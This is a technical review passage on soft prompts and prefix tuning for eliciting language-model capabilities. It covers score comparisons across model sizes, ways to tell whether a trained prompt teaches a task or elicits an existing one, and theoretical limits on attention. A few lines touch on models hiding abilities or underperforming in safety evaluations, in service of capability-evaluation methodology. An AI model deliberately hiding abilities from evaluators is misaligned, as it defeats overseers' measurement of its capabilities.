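Lester and colleagues trained soft prompts for five sizes of T5 and tested them on SuperGLUE, a set of eight English comprehension tasks with an average score out of 100. At 11 billion parameters, soft prompts matched the stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning, which trained the model on all eight tasks together. Single soft prompts averaged 90.5 at this size. The paper shows results for the other sizes mostly in graphs, but *SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) gives exact scores for a similar comparison. Vu and colleagues also measured scores on the development sets they used to choose when to stop training.

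| | 60M | 220M | 770M | 3B | 11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 62.8 | 73.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 89.9 |
| Soft prompt | 59.8 | 63.1 | 74.5 | 79.2 | 88.8 |
| Difference | 3.0 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| SPoT | 64.5 | 73.2 | 82.7 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Fine-tuning with SPoT's extra data | 64.6 | 79.2 | 84.5 | 88.0 | 90.1 |

The difference between soft prompts and fine-tuning shrinks steadily from 10.6 points at 220 million parameters to 1.1 in the largest model. The smallest model is an exception, with a difference of only 3.0, probably because fine-tuning also worked badly on it. A small difference can mean that the soft prompt works well or that fine-tuning works badly.

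The scores may also have converged because there was little room left to improve. The fine-tuned 11-billion-parameter model scored 89.9, and the human baseline on the public leaderboard is 89.8. But soft prompts also caught up in relative terms. At 220 million parameters, the soft-prompted model fell 36.9 points short of a perfect score and the fine-tuned model fell 26.3 short, so the soft-prompted model's shortfall was 40% larger. At 11 billion, the shortfalls were 11.2 and 10.1 points, so it was only 11% larger.

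The trend also depends on how the models were pre-trained. T5 originally learned to fill gaps in a text, so it had never had to continue ordinary text. Lester and colleagues therefore trained each model for 100,000 further steps on ordinary text prediction before freezing it. When they skipped this, the smallest model did better than the next three sizes. On many tasks, those three never learned to give one of the permitted answers and scored zero, because they copied parts of the question or wrote nothing. The results hardly varied between runs, so chance doesn't explain them. The largest model did well with or without this extra training. It also did well however the soft prompt's starting values were chosen, while the small models were much more sensitive to that choice.

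An evaluator could easily have misread those zeros as a lack of ability. The soft prompt had failed to make up for the mismatch, and the models did much better on the same tasks after a little more training on text prediction.

### What a better starting point adds

In SPoT, Vu and colleagues first trained one soft prompt on a mixture of other language tasks, then used its values as the starting values for each SuperGLUE task's prompt. The best mixture was GLUE, an older collection of eight tasks. Starting from the GLUE prompt added 10.1 points for the 220-million-parameter model and 2.4 for the 11-billion-parameter one.

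The gains didn't shrink steadily as models grew, although those two figures suggest that the benefit fades with size. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 4.7, 10.1, 8.2, 9.5 and 2.4 points. The 3-billion-parameter model gained nearly as much as the 220-million one, while the largest, which already scored 88.8, gained much less than either.

Besides changing the starting point, Vu and colleagues trained for 262,144 steps instead of 30,000. For the 220-million-parameter model, the longer training alone raised the score from 63.1 to 66.6, and the better starting point then raised it to 73.2. So about a third of the 10.1-point gain came from longer training. When the final prompt was trained for 30,000 steps, the better starting point added 7.6 points.

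With SPoT, soft prompts matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning at every size except 220 million parameters, where they trailed by half a point. Vu and colleagues conclude that a soft prompt doesn't need a huge model to match fine-tuning. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because SPoT also trained on GLUE. When the fine-tuned models trained on GLUE first too, they led by 6.0 points at 220 million parameters and 1.8 at 770 million, while soft prompts led slightly at the two largest sizes. Size still mattered, but much of the original difference came from the training procedure. An evaluator who trained a soft prompt in the ordinary way would have scored most of these models 8 to 10 points lower than they could have scored with a better soft prompt.

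### The picture since 2025

Belanec, Pecher and colleagues (2025), in *PEFT-Bench*, tested soft prompts on a more recent model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 27 datasets that included mathematics and programming. They compared them with several other methods that train few parameters. The most popular is LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trained matrices to the model's weights. If the T5 results depended only on size, a model with 8 billion parameters should have a difference of a few points. Instead, the average over the 27 datasets is 50.2 with soft prompts and 77.9 with LoRA. (The paper's own averages are slightly different, at 50.0 and 80.1.)

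The model without any training averages 56.6, so the soft prompts made it worse. They lowered the score on 21 of the 27 datasets. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the score fell from 9.6 to 0, and on a test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 43.6 to 5.6. Belanec and colleagues explain that the methods based on soft prompts sometimes led the model to give the same answer every time.

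Poor settings are the most likely cause. The benchmark used a learning rate of 0.00005 for every method, which is 6,000 times smaller than the one Lester and colleagues used for T5. The optimisers differ, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Belanec and colleagues say that better results would probably require tuning the settings for each dataset. Their benchmark measures how well these methods work with little adjustment. It can't show how good the best soft prompt for this model is, and because it covers only one model, it can't show a trend with size. But it does rule out the simple reading of the T5 results, that soft prompts will match fine-tuning in any large enough model.

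On GSM8K, soft prompts lowered the untrained model's score from 79.2 to 73.6, while LoRA lowered it to 69.1. Both methods trained on written solutions, and Belanec and colleagues suspect that this kind of training is poorly suited to long chains of reasoning.

Recent comparisons across several models mostly leave out soft prompts. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen and Llama models. Full fine-tuning reached the same or a lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. In October 2026, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* still cited Lester and colleagues and a 2023 paper for the claim that methods with few trainable parameters catch up as models grow, but its own experiments used only models of one size. The 2021 result is still the standard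 reference, although the models people now evaluate differ from T5 in design, training and scale.

### How many vectors each size needs

The largest T5 model gave strong results with a single soft prompt vector, while most of the smaller ones needed more. Lester and colleagues suggest that larger models need less signal from the prompt to reach a target behaviour.

But each vector has 512 numbers in the smallest T5 and 4,096 in the largest, so one vector in the largest model has as many numbers as eight in the smallest. The larger model's advantage may therefore come partly from its wider vectors. A fairer test would compare prompts that contain the same total count of numbers. The experiment tested prompts of 5 and 20 vectors but no lengths in between, so it doesn't show whether eight vectors would have been enough for the smallest model.

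### How much the score rises

Nordby's experiments compare the same frozen model with and without a soft prompt, but the comparisons across sizes stop at 410 million parameters. In the token-skipping task, a model predicts the token several places ahead instead of the next one. The table gives the loss on held-out text for a skip distance of eight tokens.

| | 70M | 160M | 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
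| No soft prompt | 27.8 | 22.1 | 12.3 |
| 1 vector | 21.2 | 10.9 | 7.48 |
| 4 vectors | 11.2 | 10.3 | 7.26 |
| 16 vectors | 10.0 | 9.41 | 7.16 |
| 64 vectors | 9.75 | 8.51 | 7.10 |
| Total gain | 18.05 | 13.59 | 5.20 |
| Share of the gain from one vector | 37% | 82% | 93% |

The smallest model gained more than three times as much as the largest, so on this measure soft prompts helped small models more. The largest model got nearly all of its gain from one vector, while the smallest got little more than a third of its gain that way. To bring the loss down to 10.5, the smallest model needed between 5 and 16 vectors, the middle one between 2 and 4, and the largest only one.

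However, the large gain in the smallest model doesn't mean that it had a hidden ability to skip tokens. The models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A predictor that knew nothing and gave every token the same probability would have a loss of

ln 50,000 ≈ 10.8

Without a soft prompt, the smallest model did far worse than this. Its loss was 27.8, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about one in a trillion. It had no instruction to skip ahead, so it was confidently predicting something else. Just becoming less confident could account for 94% of its total gain, by lowering its loss from 27.8 to 10.8. For the largest model, the same step accounts for only 28%.

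The order reverses if the drop in loss is measured instead from 10.8, the loss from uniform guessing. The smallest model's loss ended 1.1 below that level, the middle model's 2.3 below and the largest model's 3.7 below. Compared with uniform guessing, the smallest model gave the correct token about 3 times the probability, and the largest gave it about 41 times.

Even that may be weak evidence of skipping. Some tokens are much more common than others, so a predictor that ignored the text and used only token frequencies would also beat uniform guessing. The largest model's sample predictions included a comma and "The", and Nordby suspects that the soft prompt may only have pushed it towards common tokens. The paper doesn't report the loss of a predictor based on token frequencies, which would be a better baseline.

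Which models gain more also depends on the skip distance. Nordby writes that soft prompts help the smaller models more, but this holds only for skips of four and eight. For a skip of one, the smallest model gained 3.9 and the largest 4.5. For a skip of two, the gains were 4.5 and 4.9. Without a soft prompt, the largest model's loss rose only from 10.3 to 12.3 as the distance grew, while the smallest model's rose from 12.1 to 27.8. Small models therefore appear to gain more at long distances almost entirely because they did so badly without a soft prompt.

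In Nordby's pathfinding task, the gains hardly varied with model size. The model received an 8-by-8 board as text and had to list the moves from one square to another around obstacles, or write a letter meaning there was no path. With the best prompt length for each model, the loss fell from 4.00 to 0.638 in the smallest model, from 3.80 to 0.593 in the middle one and from 3.69 to 0.544 in the largest, which are gains of 3.4, 3.2 and 3.1. In each model, the first vector provided between 83% and 85% of the gain.

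Here too, some of the gain was easy to get, because the answers use only six symbols: four directions, one for arrival and one for an unsolvable board. Guessing evenly among them would give a loss of about 1.8 per symbol, so roughly 60% to 65% of each gain could come just from learning which symbols to write. The losses after training are well below 1.8, so the models had also learned something about which symbol comes next. We can't tell from the scores whether they had learned to find paths or had picked up simpler regularities, such as which moves tend to follow each other.

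Before comparing gains across model sizes, an evaluator should therefore work out what a model could score by knowing only the form of the answer. Gains up to that level show that the model has stopped giving the wrong kind of answer. For tests scored by accuracy, the equivalent level is the score from random guessing, and a model that breaks the required format can start well below it.

### Whether better text prompts help small models more

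In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested text-prompt search on much larger models than Nordby's. They used EvoPrompt, which mutates and recombines prompts over several rounds. On SST-5, where the model rates film reviews on a five-level scale, accuracy rose by 12% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter one. For DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, it rose by 1.1% in relative terms, from 56.0 to 56.6.

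Zhou and colleagues found similar trends on their other three datasets. One optimised prompt described the text as a "news article", and they plausibly suggest that this hint may help a small model more because a large one can identify the type of text without it. However, the tasks were easy, the largest model came from a different family, and the study did not include models trained to reason at length. The gains Aali and colleagues found on HELM also tended to be larger for weaker models, ranging from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B.

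*PRIME* (2026) found the same tendency on algorithmic reasoning problems. Doubling a model's size added about 7.8 points of accuracy with basic prompts, but only about 3.1 with optimised prompts. With optimised prompts, Gemma3-12B reached 88.2% and Gemma3-27B reached 89.5%. The bigger models had less room to improve, so the gap would have narrowed somewhat even if better prompts removed the same share of errors at every size.

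On harder problems, model size can matter far more than the prompt. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) compares two open models from OpenAI in a mathematics competition, with eight attempts at each problem. The model with 120 billion parameters scored 39.3 and the one with 20 billion scored 31.0, while changing the prompts moved scores by at most about 2 points.

Many text prompt searches depend on how well a model rewrites prompts, which complicates these comparisons in a way that soft prompts avoid. Hazman and colleagues note that small models are more sensitive to the wording of prompts, which should leave them more to gain, but a small model may not rewrite prompts well enough to find better wording. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, reduced this problem by using Gemini 3.5 Flash for all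 the rewriting. They ran six search methods on eight other recent models, with 559 chess puzzles for training and 559 for testing.

The starting scores in that study ranged from 5.8% for GPT-4o Mini to 31.9% for Muse Spark 1.2. All of these current models therefore had a lot of room to improve on a hard task, whereas Zhou and colleagues found little room on easy ones. Searching raised, lowered or didn't change the score, depending on the model and the method. Format was still part of the problem, since Muse Spark gave an illegal or unreadable move 9% of the time even though the prompt listed every legal one. Most of the developers don't publish their models' sizes, so the results can't show how the gains relate to parameter count.

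### What doesn't carry over to frontier models

None of these studies compares soft prompts across several sizes of one model family above 11 billion parameters. Erkan and colleagues trained soft prompts for Ministral-14B, and the object-detection study did so for Gemma-4-12B, but neither compared sizes. The text-prompt studies include much larger models, but where a text search finds no improvement, a soft prompt might still produce one.

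The T5 results are a poor basis for predicting how closely a soft prompt would match fine-tuning on a frontier model. They come from short-answer tasks on a benchmark where the largest T5 had already reached the human baseline. A frontier model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and training a soft prompt on the final answer alone doesn't show the model which reasoning to use. The T5 results also don't justify testing a frontier model with a single vector. One vector was enough for an 11-billion-parameter model on those tasks, but a hundred vectors with poor settings made an 8-billion-parameter model worse.

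Nordby's figures apply even less well to frontier models, because the comparisons across sizes involve such small models. They are not evidence that frontier models have little to gain because of their size. A frontier model may follow a plain request well on familiar tasks and still underperform on unusual tasks, which are often the ones that matter in a safety evaluation.

A developer could settle much of this by testing a family of models that share their training data and differ only in size. It would need to score each model with a plain prompt, with the best text prompt, with a soft prompt and after fine-tuning, on tasks where even the largest model scores well below the maximum. It would also have to tune the soft prompt's settings separately for each size, because otherwise the comparison could reflect which model happened to suit the chosen learning rate.

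## When does the prompt teach the task instead of revealing what the model can do?

A trained prompt teaches the task when the model's correct answers depend on information from the training examples, and it elicits an existing ability when they depend on what the model's weights already contained. Training often does both, and the score doesn't show how much of each occurred. In the best-studied case, factual questions for BERT, well over half of the gain from soft prompts came on questions that a program with no pre-training can answer from the training facts.

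Suppose a model can already multiply but writes its answers in the wrong form. A prompt that gets it to put the result after four hash signs teaches it a format and elicits its multiplication. A prompt that contained the multiplication table would also teach multiplication. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* explains that the difference matters for safety because people with little data and computing power may be able to elicit an ability a model already has. Teaching a model a new ability usually takes more data and computing power.

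### How much a soft prompt can carry

A soft prompt of ten vectors, or 40,960 numbers, takes up about 82 kilobytes, but training probably can't use all of that. Kuratov and colleagues measured a capacity of 4,866 bits per vector in Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, the ten vectors would hold around 49,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes, which is about a thousand words of plain text.

A useful shortcut needs far less. The rule "always answer French" picks out one language, and with 32 languages to choose from, that takes

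log₂ 32 = 5 bits

A rule that always gives the most common answer can score well. In the facts Zhong and colleagues used, French is the right answer to 60% of the questions about people's native languages, and Antarctica to 72% of the questions about which continent a place is on. A soft prompt has more than enough capacity to store shortcuts like these. It is less clear whether the training examples contain shortcuts that also work on new questions, or whether training finds them.

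### Predicting facts without a language model

Zhong and colleagues used separate facts for training and testing. Learning that Dante was born in Florence, for example, should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born. They checked this assumption with two simple programs that had seen only the training facts.

One program always gave the most common training answer for the relation, and it got 17.3% of the test facts right. The other was a Naive Bayes classifier, which also looks at the words in the subject's name. For each possible answer *o* and a name made up of the words w₁, …, w_k, it calculates

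P(o) × P(w₁ | o) × … × P(w_k | o)

and chooses the answer with the highest result. It estimates all these probabilities by counting in the training facts. This program got 24.6% right, while BERT with handwritten prompts got 31.1%.

Naive Bayes's accuracy varied greatly between relations. It scored 59.6% at naming what an organisation is a member of, compared with 2.2% for always giving the most common answer. It had apparently learned that an organisation with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. It scored 62.0% at naming a product's manufacturer, because product names often include the manufacturer's name, as in Chevrolet Impala. It scored only 0.3% on capital cities, where no two countries share an answer.

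### Prompts for networks that know nothing

To test whether prompts exploit such patterns, Zhong and colleagues trained prompts for two controls, a network with BERT's architecture but random weights and a copy of BERT with only its token embeddings randomized. The fully random network contains no factual knowledge, so any correct answers on the test set must come from the facts used to train the prompt.

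When only the model's embeddings were random, both AutoPrompt and soft prompts recovered some "facts". When all the weights were random, AutoPrompt recovered none, but soft prompts still recovered some. Most, but not all, of these were cases where the most common answer was right, so the soft prompts had also learned links between names and answers. When Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned the random networks instead, they got more answers right, so the training facts contained patterns the prompts had missed.

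Genewein and colleagues similarly found that soft prompts could turn an untrained transformer into a good predictor of their coin-flip sequences, and that they worked much better than any sequence of real tokens of the same length. A network with random weights still transforms its input in complicated ways, and because soft prompt vectors can take any value, gradient descent can search for ones that move the output toward the right prediction. But this is a simple task. For a single coin of known bias, the ideal prediction is the same probability every time. The result doesn't imply that a soft prompt could teach an untrained network a much harder task, such as playing chess.

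In *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*, Hu (2024) proved that soft prompts can, in principle, teach a suitably built transformer to memorise any finite dataset. But Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) showed in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* that this construction needs prompts far too long to use in practice. At the size of BERT-base, memorising two pairs of inputs and outputs, each two tokens long, would take a prompt length of more than 10^(10^640).

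*Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization* (2025) gives a far more practical figure. It proves that a transformer of fixed size can memorise *n* examples of *N* tokens with a prompt whose length grows roughly as

√(nN)

Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, 640 examples of 100 tokens would need about √64,000 ≈ 253 vectors. In experiments, randomly initialised transformers memorised finite datasets through trained prompts. Meyer and colleagues prove that the number of pairs any given transformer can reliably memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and cannot exceed a fixed ceiling however long the prompt is. This stricter limit depends on their own assumptions, which include a maximum size for the vectors.

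Memorising the training examples wouldn't raise a score on a held-out test set unless the same questions appear in both. If the sets share no questions, the risk is that the prompt encodes a pattern that holds in both, which even a very short prompt can do.

### Easy and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues next asked how much of the improvement would remain without the guessable facts. They called a test fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of the fine-tuned random networks got it right, and hard otherwise. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each group, averaged over relations.

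| Prompt | Easy (10,546 facts) | Hard (23,493 facts) |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Handwritten plus paraphrases | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Soft prompt, handwritten start | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Soft prompts beat handwritten ones by 34.1 points on the easy facts and by 8.7 on the hard ones. When these gains are weighted by the sizes of the two groups, nearly two thirds of the improvement came from easy facts, though this is approximate because the percentages are averages over relations. On the hard facts, soft prompts still beat AutoPrompt by 6.3 points. Zhong and colleagues conclude that soft prompts are better both at learning from the training data and at eliciting facts from the model.

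The split between easy and hard facts can mislead in both directions. BERT may well have learned many of the easy facts in pre-training, since it got 41.5% of them right with handwritten prompts, which weren't fitted to the training data. Discarding every easy fact would therefore understate what BERT knew. Zhong and colleagues also warn that hard facts may still be guessable, because the failure of three methods doesn't prove that no pattern exists. For example, a pre-trained model can recognise an Italian-sounding name, and a prompt could be trained to favour Rome for people with such names. A right answer would then come partly from the model and partly from the training data, and it wouldn't show that the model had learned the fact about that person.

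Learning the common answers also caused some errors. Asked which continent Snowdon is on, BERT answered "Wales" with the handwritten prompt, which is the right location but not a continent. With a paraphrased prompt it correctly answered "Europe", but with both AutoPrompt and the soft prompt it answered "Antarctica". The soft prompt did get the right cities for where two politicians had worked, Oslo and Ottawa, while AutoPrompt gave Copenhagen and Montreal. Individual answers like these can reveal that a prompt favors one common answer, but they can't establish where a score came from.

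### Searching for text doesn't avoid the problem

AutoPrompt is less safe than its score of zero on the random network implies. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the search failed there because the setting was too difficult. By the same rough calculation, about five sixths of AutoPrompt's improvement over handwritten prompts came from easy facts, a larger share than for soft prompts. For six relations, it found prompts that made the real BERT give the most common training answer more than 95% of the time.

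The filter that Shin and colleagues put on their prompts did not stop the search from producing prompts that favoured one answer. When the task was to name the position a person had held, the search added "explorers voting municipal", an arrow and "consecrated" after the person's name. BERT then predicted "bishop" for everyone in the test set. Those five tokens carry about 75 bits, more than enough to favour one answer.

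Cao (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, is harsher about this line of work, concluding that earlier good scores came mainly from biased prompts that had overfitted quirks of the dataset. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) are more cautious in *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey of research on factual knowledge in language models. They say it is still unclear whether optimised prompts leak new knowledge into the model. A better prompt might instead work because it resembles the model's pre-training text, and that would be elicitation.

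A text prompt can hold less information than a soft prompt. Yu and colleagues prove that for some sets of questions, no fixed-weight transformer can produce every possible set of answers using text prompts of reasonable length. This makes it harder to store a whole answer key in a text prompt, but the prompt can still favour bishops. When the text is readable, as with GEPA's advice about parishes and regions, anyone can see what came from the training examples.

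### What an evaluator can check

Training briefly, as Erkan and colleagues did with their limit of 80 steps, makes it harder to teach the model anything complicated, but it protects less well against simple patterns. If 60% of answers are French, a few dozen of the roughly 640 training examples are enough to show that. Scoring knowledge separately from format helps more, as long as the judge doesn't score the model too leniently before training, as Erkan and colleagues' judge may have done.

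Controls with random weights or random labels can detect some cases where the prompt teaches the task, but a control that detects no teaching is only weak evidence that there was none. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained prefixes to make GPT-2 label words by part of speech, such as noun or verb. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and a copy with random weights. They then repeated the experiment after giving every distinct word a random label, which the model could not have learned in pre-training.

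| | Real labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained GPT-2 | 94.28% | 74.48% |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 13.14% | 7.66% |
| Most common label every time | 12.58% | 6.58% |

The prefix learned enough arbitrary labels on the pre-trained model to get three quarters of the words right, but on the network with random weights it appeared to learn almost nothing beyond the most common label. Testing only the random network would therefore underestimate how much a prefix can learn. Li and colleagues suggest that noise in the random network may make it harder for the prefix to learn. A pre-trained model already distinguishes between words, which presumably makes it easier to attach a new label to each one.

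Li and colleagues interpret their results more favourably, arguing that success on random labels depends on the model's internal representations as well as on the prefix. They take the near-failure on the random network as a sign that prefixes learn little on their own. That is reasonable if the question is whether the prefix could do the task without the model, but an evaluator wants to know whether the answers came from the training data, and random labels can only have come from there. Still, teaching was easier in this setting than in most soft-prompt evaluations, because prefix tuning trains vectors at every layer, there were 116,000 training examples, and many words must have appeared in both training and testing.

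It is therefore useful to supplement the random network by repeating the training on the same pre-trained model with shuffled answers. This shows how much the prompt can learn by association alone. It can't detect patterns that exist only in the true answers, such as the link between "football" and FIFA, because shuffling destroys them.

An evaluator can also change the test so that shortcuts stop working, as Qin and Eisner did by allowing each answer to appear in only one set. The survey by Youssef and colleagues describes WIKI-UNI, a set of facts in which every answer is equally common. It also describes a way to correct prompts that favour particular answers, by making all the possible answers equally probable when the question names no subject. An evaluator can quickly check for this bias by removing the subject from the question. If the model still answers "bishop", the prompt is supplying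 the answer.

The evaluator could go further and test on unrelated content, for example by training a soft prompt on history questions and testing it on chemistry questions in the same format. Any improvement might come from a better format or a clearer idea of what kind of answer is expected, but not from chemistry in the training examples. Janusko and colleagues ran a milder version of this test when they tried their toxicity prompts on texts from another source. However, a prompt trained on history may be worse at eliciting the model's chemistry knowledge, so a low score would be hard to interpret.

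### Measuring the lesson in bits

All these checks look for particular ways of teaching. Excess description length instead counts the bits a model takes in, whatever the content. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (January 2026) defines it for fine-tuning, and the calculation goes like this:

1. Before each training example, record the model's loss on the correct answer. Then train on that example and move on to the next.
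2. Add up the losses from this first pass through the data.
3. Finish training and measure the average loss on a held-out test set.
4. Multiply that average by the number of training examples and subtract the result from the sum in step 2.

With θ for the trained numbers, ℓ for the loss on one example and L_test for the average loss on the test set, the formula is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

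where θᵢ₋₁ are the values just before example *i* and θ* the final ones. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A loss of 3 bits means that the model gave the right answer a probability of 1/8. It is also the length of the message you would need to send the answer to someone who has the same model. The sum is then the cost of sending all the training answers while both models learn along the way, and the subtracted term is what an equal number of new answers would cost after training. The difference is the part of the message that the model has absorbed and can use again.

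Take two models that each face 100 questions with 16 possible answers. Both start by guessing, at a loss of 4 bits, and both end at 0.5 bits on the test set. Model A works out what the task is after ten examples, and model B improves slowly, with an average loss of 3 bits over the first pass:

Model A: (10 × 4 + 90 × 0.5) − 100 × 0.5 = 85 − 50 = 35 bits

Model B: (100 × 3) − 100 × 0.5 = 300 − 50 = 250 bits

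A's scores before and after training match B's, but B took in about seven times as much. This suggests A mostly had the ability already and B had to learn it.

In one of the paper's toy models, the labels are random choices among 16 answers, so the loss on new questions stays at 4 bits however long training lasts, and the measure comes to 400 − 100 × 4 = 0. The model may memorise every training answer, but that doesn't help it with new questions. In experiments with real models, the measure was also close to zero when the labels were shuffled. Another toy model explains why elicitation can take so little information. Someone who asks "What is 2 + 2?" might want "4" or "a simple addition problem". If the model can give either, a single example may be enough to show which is wanted.

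Each example adds less than the one before when training elicits an ability, but can add more for a while when training teaches a new one. This is because the model may need to learn several pieces before any of them helps with new questions. The best evidence for this difference comes from an experiment in which researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication. A later task that depended on that skill then took 10 to 100 times less information to learn. *Bits That Count* reports that in some cases a few bits from one example were enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

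*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, which counts trained parameters instead of bits, found that training a few thousand to tens of thousands of them recovered 95% of the gain from full fine-tuning. A soft prompt with 40,960 numbers is about that size, so it is plausibly big enough to elicit most of what fine-tuning could, although those experiments changed the model's weights instead of training a soft prompt. A soft prompt of that size also has room to teach, so the result doesn't show that it only elicits.

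No one has yet shown that bit counts separate eliciting from teaching in soft prompts. The count depends on the training algorithm, so an evaluator would have to keep the settings fixed across comparisons. Learning a format also adds bits, so the paper recommends scoring only the answer tokens.

A low bit count can also mislead. "Always answer French" takes only a few bits to learn and also works on the test set, so a prompt that learned it would gain a lot of accuracy from very little information, just as it would if it had elicited an ability the model already had. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* states that the measure can't distinguish understanding from the use of statistical regularities. An evaluator would still have to train something like Naive Bayes on the same data to find out how much accuracy the regularities alone can produce.

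## What can a soft prompt miss that fine-tuning finds?

A soft prompt can miss abilities that depend on changing how a model combines the parts of its input. The prompt only adds vectors to the input, while fine-tuning can change the calculations the model performs on it. Fine-tuning can teach very small models some tasks that no soft prompt can get them to do. It's less clear how much this matters in large models, where the effects of the added vectors build up over many layers. Gradient descent may also fail to find a soft prompt that reveals a deliberately hidden ability, even if one exists.

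### How a prompt affects attention

Transformers pass information between positions in a text through attention layers. For each position *i*, an attention layer scores how relevant every position *j* is, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The output at position *i* is the weighted average

tᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the weight on position *j* and vⱼ is a vector calculated from what is there.

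Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, worked out what happens when a trained vector joins the input. Suppose it takes a share αᵢ of the weight at position *i*. The weights still have to add up to 1, so all the others shrink by the same factor:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = αᵢ v_s + (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ

Here v_s is the vector that the layer calculates from the trained vector. If three words had weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the trained vector takes half of the total weight, the words end up with 30%, 15% and 5%, so the first word still counts twice as much as the second. The output moves toward v_s, which is the same for every input, and the input affects only how far it moves. Fine-tuning can change how the layer calculates these weights, so it could make the third word count most.

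Petrov and colleagues tested this on a transformer with a single attention layer, which they had trained to sort ten digits into ascending order. It sorted 91% of the sequences correctly. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, but prefix tuning with one vector scored 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and the prefix couldn't reverse that.

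Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. Another small transformer had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending or descending order, and adding one or two to every digit. The input didn't indicate which task to do, so the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix trained for one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%. In a 40-layer model trained the same way, a prefix of ten vectors reached 93% accuracy on a task that combined two skills, sorting the digits and then adding one. But a prefix reached only 1% on a task that required counting how often each digit occurred.

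The number of trainable parameters doesn't explain that failure. In a four-layer model, fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small added matrices, reached 92% accuracy on the counting task, while a prefix with the same number of parameters scored 0%.

This limit is partly an advantage for an evaluator, because a method that can select and combine skills but can't build new ones would be good for finding out what a model already knows. Petrov and colleagues suggest using prefix tuning this way, and say that if it fails, the model probably lacks a key skill. That conclusion is safe only if the training worked well. Soft prompts made Llama-3-8B-Instruct worse on most of Belanec and colleagues' datasets, including some where the model clearly had the skill.

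It's also debatable how much of the sorting model's ability to sort in descending order existed before fine-tuning. The model could already compare digits, which one could say is most of what the task requires. But it had never sorted in descending order, and fine-tuning may have taught it the rest.

### What changes in a deeper model

The equations compare one layer with and without a prefix, given the same input. In a deeper model, the first layer's changed output becomes the second layer's input, so the weights in the second layer can change too. Write μ for v_s and H for the fixed matrix that the second layer uses to score relevance. Leaving out the other parts of the network, Petrov and colleagues show that the score between positions *i* and *j* becomes, up to a constant factor,

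αᵢαⱼ (μ · Hμ) + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ)(tᵢ · Hμ) + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ)(μ · Htⱼ) + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ)(tᵢ · Htⱼ)

The term with μ · Htⱼ depends on the content at position *j*, so the prefix can raise the scores of some words relative to others, for example by increasing the weight on every number in a text. However, only the last term directly compares the content of two positions, and it still uses the original H. Fine-tuning can change H itself, and therefore the rule for matching words with each other. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise restricts the result to a single layer, and notes that prefixes in lower layers change what higher layers compute.

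In *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the limit on attention doesn't explain why prefix tuning does badly in modern language models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and looked at the attention weights in the final layer. After removing the prefix positions and rescaling the remaining weights, they found the pattern had changed considerably.

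They also compared the Qwen model's internal vectors in the 18th layer before and after training, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.88 with a prefix of 16 vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64. It was 0.998 with LoRA, so the prefixes changed these vectors far more than LoRA did. Yet LoRA gave much better results. On questions about dates, with one training example for each of six answers, the LLaMA model scored 67.4% with LoRA and 21.3% with prefix tuning.

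This reply corrects a common overstatement of the theory but doesn't refute the theory, which already allowed for changes in later layers. The evidence is also limited, because the attention patterns come from one example per dataset and the similarity scores describe the model's internal vectors in general, not its attention weights. A large change isn't necessarily useful. The experiments also used prefix tuning, and a soft prompt might change attention less.

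Poor training settings could explain some of the low scores. The paper gives a single learning rate of 0.00002, 15,000 times smaller than the one Lester and colleagues used for soft prompts on T5. The two methods and their optimisers differ, but the difference in learning rate is large enough that the comparison with LoRA may understate what a prefix can do.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

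*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under mild conditions, there is a dataset of two examples that no soft prompt can make a given single-layer transformer fit. Both examples end in the same token, but they differ in their earlier tokens and in the correct output at the last position.

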